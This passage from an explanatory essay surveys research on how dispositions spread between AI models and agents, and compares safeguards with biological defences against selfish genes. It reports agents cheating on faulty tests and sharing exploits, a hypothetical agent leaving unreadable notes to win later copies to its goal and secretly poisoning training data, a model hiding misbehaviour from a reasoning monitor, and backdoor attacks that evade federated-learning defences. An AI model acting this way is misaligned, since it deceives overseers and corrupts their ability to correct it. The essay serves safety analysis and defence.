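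Preferences pass between different models more easily when the teacher provides a richer signal. In another of their experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token, a method that developers increasingly use. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so they reveal part of the preference directly. In a related test, Tang and colleagues left the animal names out, and almost nothing passed from a 160-million-weight model to one with 410 million.

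Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect depends on LoRA, a common way of training adapters. In their tests, the effect peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question: one Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of replies under the system prompt from its training, and in 13% without that prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so "artifact" is probably too strong. But the effect does seem fragile, so a null result under one prompt is weak evidence about what would happen under another.

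The traits that worry people tend to be more complicated than a preference for owls, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested harder cases within a single base model. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student learned only from number sequences, which contained no names or French, but answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on those with male names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by tampering. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry more information than the finished text. Dubiński and colleagues present these results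 as proof that such transfer is possible, and don't claim that it is common.

### Agents that want to influence their successors

Nothing so far requires a model to care about what happens after its task ends. Alex Mallen asked what would happen if one did, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and "memetic" refers to ideas that spread by communication, as a catchphrase does. The argument goes roughly like this:

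1. Developers will probably give agents a long-term memory that many copies share, or retrain them every few days on recent work, because this makes them more useful.
2. Copies of a model behave differently in different situations, and now and then one may come to care about some long-term outcome.
3. Most dispositions give a copy no reason to change what later copies value. A long-term goal does, because later copies that share the goal will help to achieve it.
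4. That copy therefore leaves memories that make later copies more likely to adopt the goal, and some of those leave more.
5. A disposition that was rare at release can become common, even if the model passed every test before release.
6. Many goals of this kind are dangerous, because gaining power over the developer would serve them.

Mallen gives the example of an agent that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it writes a prominent note that people can't read, encouraging later copies to care more. After enough rounds, the concern might be strong enough for some copies to secretly poison the data for the next model. Testing for this in advance would be hard, because a developer can fill a test memory with invented notes but can't easily reproduce months of copies reading and rewriting one another's notes.

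The argument is a reason to expect such goals to have an advantage over other dispositions. Whether they spread depends on how many later copies each carrier wins over on average, which Mallen doesn't estimate. If the average is 1.2 per round, a disposition that starts in one copy out of 10,000 would reach about 38 in 10,000 after 20 rounds. At 0.8, it would almost disappear. Regularly deleting memories, or using a model that tends to ignore strange notes, could bring the average below 1.

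Mallen acknowledges how speculative this is, reports no clear example, and leaves open whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or retraining. The essay also describes reward-based training as a poor way to pass on values, which matters for loops like Composer's. A copy in such a loop can influence its successor only through its actions, and the developer's scoring determines how strongly training reinforces them. To exploit that, a copy would already have to be gaming its training, perhaps in coordination with other copies, and it is unclear how well it could pass on anything specific. Training a model to imitate transcripts would be a better route, because the words themselves shape the successor.

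A different objection from readers of the essay was that selection among written memories is weaker than selection by reinforcement learning, so it is unlikely to produce power-seeking goals after release if intense training has not already done so. They also argued that a memory that helps only after six months goes through few rounds of selection, while one that helps with today's task can spread many times. They expected the first behaviors to spread to be those that training already tends to produce, such as sloppy work or cheating on tests.

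The reply was that work continues in deployment, whereas a training exercise ends. A model in training therefore has little reason to care what its next version does, but an agent halfway through a real project has an obvious reason to want its successor to carry on in the same spirit. Both sides were making claims about the psychology of systems that mostly don't exist yet. The objectors seem to have the stronger argument where memories are short notes in plain text, but there is much less evidence about opaque memories or frequent retraining.

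### Continual learning as a wider source of drift

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) takes up Mallen's argument in a series of essays on continual learning, meaning lasting updates to an agent while it is in use. It adds two other ways an agent's goals could change.

One route is the work itself. Developers choose training tasks with some care, but users choose the tasks an agent does in deployment. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from similar incentives might change in a similar way. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. This kind of change can happen without the agent wanting to influence anyone, and Composer's convenient questions are a small example.

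The other route is reflection. An agent that meets conflicts among its goals may settle on a simpler principle that covers them, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Until recently, a chatbot lost its conclusions when the chat ended. With shared memory, every copy can start from a conclusion that one copy reached. The essay suggests that the routes could combine: an agent picks up a bad habit on the job, turns it into a general goal by reflection, and passes it on. Each step is plausible, but no experiment has combined them.

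How bad this could get depends mainly on whether the updates are bounded, so that they can't take the agent far from the version the developer tested, and legible, so that people can read them. Changes to a file of notes can be both, while changes to weights are usually neither. The drawback of text is that an agent can copy its files to a new machine far more easily than it could steal its weights.

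According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents whose updates are both unbounded and opaque. Composer's updates were opaque, because they changed all the weights, but they were limited by tests before each release and by a reward that Cursor controlled.

### Cheating that spreads between running agents

Memetic spread with no goal behind it is now well documented. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents on the same team could see a record of one another's submissions.

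Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, and the record also showed them code that worked. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

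No weights changed in any of these experiments. The cheating spread through text that the agents read while they worked, and most of it did not last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. Ordinary notes evidently passed on little of the cheating here, which is mild evidence that cheating does not spread easily through memory. But nobody had asked the agents to write persuasive notes, and they had no apparent reason to.

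There are also less controlled cases. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind study of about 100 agents trying to prove mathematical statements. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, and concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread memetically. It adds that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

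Mallen's remark that there were no clear examples is now partly out of date, because in these cases a behaviour passed from copy to copy through shared text. The behaviour was a shortcut that brought an immediate benefit, much as the objectors expected. The cases don't show an agent trying to shape its successors' values.

Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting misalignment if they entered a training set, but the design of the experiments gives some reason for concern. When every correct solution to a problem fails a test, an automatic check accepts only cheats. A developer who trained the next checkpoint on accepted work from a fleet of agents would therefore be training only on cheats for those problems.

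## Do the body's safeguards have working counterparts in machine learning?

If a model cheats and its output passes an automatic check, that output can enter the next model's training data and may make that model cheat more often. The cheat resembles a meiotic driver, a gene that biases inheritance in its own favor, so the body's safeguards against selfish genes and cells may suggest ways to stop it. Four of these safeguards have counterparts in machine learning, all of which work to some extent. Monitoring is the weakest match, because most of the genome benefits from suppressing a driver, while a monitor has no similar majority that benefits from its work.

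### A toy model of a spreading disposition

The following model is an illustration and describes no real system. Suppose a disposition, such as a habit of cheating on tests, appears in a share $p$ of the traces that deployed copies send back. Those traces enter training with weight $1+t$, where other traces have weight 1, perhaps because cheating scores well. A filter then removes a fraction $c$ of them and nothing else. The disposition's share of the training data is

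$$p' = \frac{p(1+t)(1-c)}{p(1+t)(1-c) + (1-p)}.$$

While $p$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the share is multiplied by about $(1+t)(1-c)$ and grows if that product exceeds 1. A rare meiotic driver spreads under the same condition, where $c$ is the harm it does to its carriers.

If cheating traces get 50% extra weight and the filter catches 30% of them, the factor is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. A disposition that starts in one trace in 10,000 would then reach half of all traces after 189 rounds, or about 39 days at five hours a round. To reverse the trend, the filter would have to catch more than a third of the cheating traces. Meiosis limits $t$ to 1, because a driver can reach at most all of its carrier's offspring. Training has no such limit, so if a faulty reward makes each cheating trace count ten times, the filter has to catch more than 90% of them.

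The equation covers one round. For growth to continue, the trained model has to show the disposition in its own traces, which then feed the next round. Composer's broken tool calls met this condition, but a one-off poisoning usually doesn't. If 250 planted documents teach a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger, hardly any user will type the trigger, so the model's traces will contain almost no gibberish for the next round to multiply. The backdoor can still do harm, but it isn't a driver, and lowering the growth factor won't remove it. The irrelevant phrase planted among correct maths answers was a mixed case, because an attacker introduced it and the honest models then began writing it themselves.

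Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a more general loop. Users choose among a model's outputs, and the next model trains on their choices. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the share of any output $x$ changes by

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r}\right]},$$

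where $t$ now counts the rounds, $r(x)$ is how much users like $x$, and the denominator is the average of $e^{r}$ over everything the model currently produces. Eventually the best-liked outputs crowd out the rest.

Developers often want this. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model retrained on selected planning traces from earlier versions solved more than twice as many tasks within five generations. The paper warns that when users select the traces, their choices act as an implicit reward that is hard to control. That reward may also change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift in response to a model's outputs.

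Models also copy their predecessors imperfectly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. Under plain imitation, the traits mostly held steady or faded. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually damaged the model's writing, and one model with the superstitious trait eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

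Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models using only lists of numbers. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, a loss of about 10% per generation. In the toy model, this roughly means that the owl traces would need about 11% extra weight after filtering to keep the preference steady. A disposition that nothing favours will therefore tend to fade, but a fairly small advantage could sustain it.

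The four safeguards act on different parts of this loop:

| In the body | In machine learning | Effect in the toy model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis | Caps on each contributor's influence | Lowers $t$ | Honest but unusual contributors count for less |
| Separate germ line | Frozen weights and fresh starts | Slows the loop or weakens copying | The model learns less from use |
| Suppressor genes | Monitors and audits | Raises $c$ | Constant upkeep and false alarms |
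| Selection on whole organisms | Release tests, staged rollout, rollback | Discards a whole round | Delay, and blind spots outside the tests |

### Caps on influence

For updates, the nearest equivalent of fair meiosis is norm clipping. The server measures the length of each update $u$ and shrinks it if it exceeds a limit $C$:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; u\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|u\|}\right).$$

In the earlier example, nine contributors sent +1 and a tenth sent −19, so the average was −1. With a limit of 1.5, the −19 counts as −1.5 and the average is +0.75.

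*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks then known and that adding noise helped further, but noted that a better attack might exist within the clipping limit. In *RoFL* (2021), clipping removed much of the advantage of sending false updates. Attackers who only trained on poisoned data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of those who sent false updates. The paper also notes that selecting participants at random from a large pool makes it hard for an attacker to control a large share of them in every round.

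Clipping can still allow a lot of harm. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in models trained on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70% of the time after clipping. When contributors also added enough noise to protect their privacy, the backdoors worked 43 to 55% of the time.

Differential privacy can precisely define a cap on one contributor's influence. If it protects each contributor as a whole, one contributor's presence can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance. The cap is loose, though. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor is about 20, so a bad model that would otherwise arise once in 1,000 runs could arise once in 50. Two cooperating attackers square the factor, to about 400.

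Keeping $\varepsilon$ even that low takes a lot of noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, Kale (2026) works through a case with 250 organisations, 25 of which take part in each of 100 rounds. Noise with a standard deviation of twice the clipping limit keeps $\varepsilon$ just under 3. At 1.1 times the limit, a common choice for a single training run, $\varepsilon$ exceeds 6. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived this type of protection if attackers made up 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it also badly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

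Differential privacy gives no comparable cap when it protects single examples, because one contributor may supply thousands of them. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems of this kind in which contributors add the noise themselves. The noise weakened the backdoor but also made poisoned updates look like honest ones, so defences that search for outliers missed them. The researchers then let the compromised contributors coordinate their noise so that it hid each update but cancelled out in the total. This attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, and every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

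The model that Ferbach and colleagues studied also has a cap: users pick one of $K$ outputs, and no output's share can grow by more than a factor of $K$ in a round. The cap matters when some users are malicious. Suppose ordinary users slightly dislike a rare behaviour, giving it a weight of 0.95, while 2% of users choose it whenever they see it. With four options, the behaviour's share is multiplied each round by 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.01, so it spreads. With two options, the factor is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.97, so it fades. Two options give the same ceiling as meiosis, a factor of two. However, offering fewer options also makes the model learn more slowly from honest choices.

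Unlike a cell counting two chromosomes, an online service can easily mistake one person for 300, so caps per account depend on identity checks. In one test in *Fake or Compromised?*, 378 fake contributors reduced accuracy by 4.9 points at an estimated cost of $378. Replacing four of them with hijacked real devices increased the drop to 7.1 points and the estimated cost to only $400.

Caps on contributors also don't help much against a behaviour that arises in the model itself. Composer's broken tool calls could appear in any customer's session, so limiting each customer to an equal share would have left the broken calls about as common as before. Cursor had to change how it scored them instead.

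### Frozen weights and fresh starts

Freezing a model's weights keeps one user's session from changing the model for everyone else, much as a separate germ line keeps liver mutations from passing to offspring. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that freezing also means people use the same model that evaluators tested. But a coding assistant frozen in January has no information about a library released in March, and it repeats a mistake however often a user corrects it.

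If the developer trains the next release on the current one's traces, freezing the weights lengthens each generation but doesn't end the loop. The 189 rounds that take 39 days at Composer's pace would take 47 years with a release every three months. A quarterly release would probably learn more per round, so this comparison overstates the slower schedule's advantage. Still, people would have months to notice a bad habit before it passed to the next release.

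A developer can get closer to a germ line by keeping an early version of the model and training a fresh copy of it on each new batch of data, so that changes to the weights never pile up. Roe and colleagues tested this with preference training (DPO). In every round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which simulates users who favour whatever the newest model does. When each round continued from the last model's weights, traits often grew to an extreme, while the writing stayed fairly coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. The models and datasets were small, but this is the most direct evidence that such a barrier works.

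The barrier stops weights, but traits can still cross it in the data. In the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, every generation started from a fresh copy of the same model, yet the preference for owls was still present after ten generations. A reasonable comparison is the small RNAs that cross into a roundworm's germ cells and fade over several generations, though the experiment can't show whether the owl preference would eventually fade too. The researchers also followed only three lineages, and they picked two of them because their first models produced plenty of usable data.

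Mixing in data from outside the loop weakens it further. If a share $s$ of each training set comes from a fixed source without the disposition, the growth factor falls to

$$(1-s)(1+t)(1-c).$$

With the factor of 1.05 from the earlier example, replacing 5% of the data would stop the growth. A factor of 2 would require replacing half. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this kind of mixing keeps the model within a bounded distance of the fixed source, although users' preferences still shift it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the analysis to malicious users. The model is still guaranteed to improve if their choices broadly agree with what honest users like, but not if they broadly oppose it, and adding real data isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

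### Monitors without a parliament

A suppressor gene spreads because it helps its carriers leave more offspring. A machine learning monitor doesn't become more common by catching cheats, so the developer has to pay for it, keep it up to date and act on what it finds.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what can happen when people have to do the checking. In their model, helpful AI systems can gain an advantage if people recognise and favour them, for instance by restoring them first after a failure. Telling these systems from others takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the effort do better and the checking can die out. The model concerns whole populations over the long run and uses no data from real monitoring. The problem should be milder inside one company, which keeps more of the benefit of auditing its own model,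 but customers and competitors also share some of it, so the company may still audit too little.

Weak distorters escape suppression in training systems, as they do in genomes. In Scott and West's model, a gene that escapes must be doing little harm, but in training, escape depends on how easily people notice the behaviour, which may have little to do with harm. ChatGPT's goblins, for example, were easy to notice but fairly harmless. An agent that leaked private data in one session in 10,000 could do serious damage, yet an auditor who read 1,000 random traces would have a 90% chance of seeing no leak. The auditor would need to read about 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

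Gradual changes are difficult to catch because each one can look acceptable on its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who push back against its refusals usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to refuse a little less. After thousands of such lessons, its original safety evaluation no longer describes how it behaves.

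A model can also keep a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt (the background instruction that comes before a user's message) and asked their three tenth-generation models the same questions. None of the 180 answers mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference for owls. When the researchers added one tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activity, again with no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. A behavioural audit without the system prompt would have missed the trait in all three models. The internal test isn't yet a practical substitute, because the researchers built it using models they knew had the trait.

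In the toy model, a filter helps only if it removes more bad traces than good ones. One guardrail model that Boisvert and colleagues tried flagged clean web-browsing traces slightly more often than poisoned ones, so its effective $c$ was slightly below zero. But monitoring works when somebody tracks the right quantity, as Cursor did with Composer's editing rate.

Penalising the misbehaviour a monitor finds can also encourage concealment. Lo and Zhao found that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties favour genuine compliance only within a range. Weak penalties don't discourage bad behaviour, and very strong ones increase the incentive to appear compliant or evade control. They cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model was strongly penalised when its written reasoning showed misbehaviour. The model continued to misbehave but concealed it. Genetic drivers may have responded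 to suppression in a similar way. The fruit fly's Sex-Ratio chromosome seems to have outlasted several suppressors by acquiring genes that defeated them.

### Testing the whole checkpoint

An animal that fails to reproduce passes on none of its genes, so natural selection can act against a harmful gene without identifying it. A release test has the same advantage, because the developer can discard a bad checkpoint without knowing what went wrong. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor runs every new Composer checkpoint through its test suites because an update may make the model worse in unexpected ways.

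Companies that build products on somebody else's model can set up their own gate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they write down which failures they can't accept, group test cases by type of risk, and run each case several times because a model's answers vary. If a new version crossed a threshold in any group, they would review it before switching.

Tests of single updates can miss a slow drift. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) puts a gate between training a model and adopting it. The gate compares the old and new versions on a set of saved situations that the training process can't access. According to the paper, limiting the change in each update does not control the total. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 updates in 30 days. If each changed up to half a percent of the model's behaviour, as much as 72%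 might change in that time, even though every update had passed. The paper therefore recommends also measuring the distance from a fixed earlier version and repeating old tests.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) presents a method that limits cumulative drift directly. Each update has a declared set of subjects it should affect, and an audit then estimates how much the model has changed elsewhere. After four ordinary updates in a row, covering medicine, law, policy and edited facts, drift outside the declared subjects reached 19.0% in a Qwen model and 41.1% in a Llama model. When the updates were anchored to the previous model's behaviour, drift was 4.3% and 5.8% respectively, within the limits that the method had certified. Four updates are far fewer than Composer gets in a month.

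The same paper shows how an average can hide damage. One anchored update that edited facts changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the update's subject, but about 90% of its answers to closely related questions. A backdoor is an extreme case of damage that an average can hide.

Natural selection tests many different animals at once on everything that affects their survival, whereas a developer typically compares two or three checkpoints on questions chosen in advance. GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in tests with users because those tests measured how much people liked the answers. A staged rollout, which gives a new checkpoint to a small share of users first, also tests it on real work. If 1% of users run 100,000 sessions a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions should appear about ten times on the first day, though the developer still needs some way to recognise it.

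If the developer discovers the failure later, they can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. This works well for a sudden fault, but a gradual one may have no obvious starting date, and rolling back also discards anything useful the model has learned since. Removing one contributor's influence is harder. Kale notes that the only complete method is to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the contributor's first round. Faster approximations can reduce the influence, but the developer can't prove that it is gone. Both approaches require records of whose data went into which version.

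### Proposals for models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses to models that change after evaluation, and calls none of them fully developed.

Drift bounds would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. This safeguard is the most developed, since the methods for anchored updates and held-out situations already supply parts of it. The harder problem is choosing a distance measure that would detect a small but dangerous change.

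Update logs would make monitoring and rollback easier by recording what a model learned from deployment, but someone reading a log of harmless-looking number lists couldn't tell that the model had learned a preference for owls from them.

A model would have a counterpart to the germ line if one part held the safety behaviour and stayed fixed while another part learned from users. In current models, the same weights hold what was learned in safety training and everything else, and it isn't clear how to divide them. Even with a clean division, changes to the learning part might bypass the fixed one.

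Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour as it changed instead of approving it once. Frequent testing is risky, however, because a model that learns from its test sessions may learn to pass tests. The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually let evaluators check whether the mechanisms behind a refusal have survived an update, but mature methods for this don't exist yet.

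Kale's document is more detailed and covers organisations that train a shared model on their agents' experience without pooling the raw records. Kale submitted it as an individual in July 2026. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no formal status as a standard and expires in January 2027.

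The draft combines most of the safeguards described above. Each training task would have to state its clipping rule, maximum number of rounds and criteria for releasing a model. The coordinator would authenticate participants and try to prevent one organisation from posing as many participants. Developers would record where training examples came from, keep trusted labels apart from untrusted content, test each model before release and store what they need to roll a model back. Kale treats robust aggregation as a useful addition, but not a substitute for testing the finished model.

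The draft acknowledges that privacy conflicts with inspection. Each deployment can choose to hide individual updates and check only the total, let a trusted component read them, or have participants prove that an update is within the size limit without revealing it. Kale lists as an open question whether existing proofs of that kind can handle updates as large as a language model's. The draft reports no test of the whole design.

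### Where the comparison breaks down

Mutations arise regardless of the defences they will meet. A driver can evolve past a suppressor only through variants that arise by chance and spread at each step. An attacker, by contrast, can study a release test, choose a trigger the test doesn't cover, and behave honestly for months before using it. A safeguard that has held up against accidental misbehaviour may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied it.

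Inheritance also works differently. A gene passes on whole or not at all, so if one fly in 1,000 carries a driver, that fly has all of it. When a server averages 1,000 updates, every copy of the model gets a thousandth of each, so a lone contributor's change may be too diluted to have any effect. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to natural selection in 1867. He argued that if offspring blended their parents' traits, a rare new trait would fade before selection could spread it. Darwin had no good answer, although Gregor Mendel had published evidence in 1866 that hereditary factors stay discrete. Biologists largely ignored Mendel's evidence until 1900.

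Behaviour learned from traces falls in between. A model can cheat outright in 1% of its sessions, and training can reward those sessions separately from the rest. The toy model assumes that behaviour is discrete in this way, so meiotic drive is a closer comparison for a loop like Composer's than for phones that send weight changes to be averaged.

Developers can also read the training data, change the reward within hours and restore a model from last month, none of which a genome can do. But a wild population nearly always includes some animals without the driver, and selection can favour them. After an update to a fleet of identical copies, the only models without the new behaviour are earlier versions the developer has saved.
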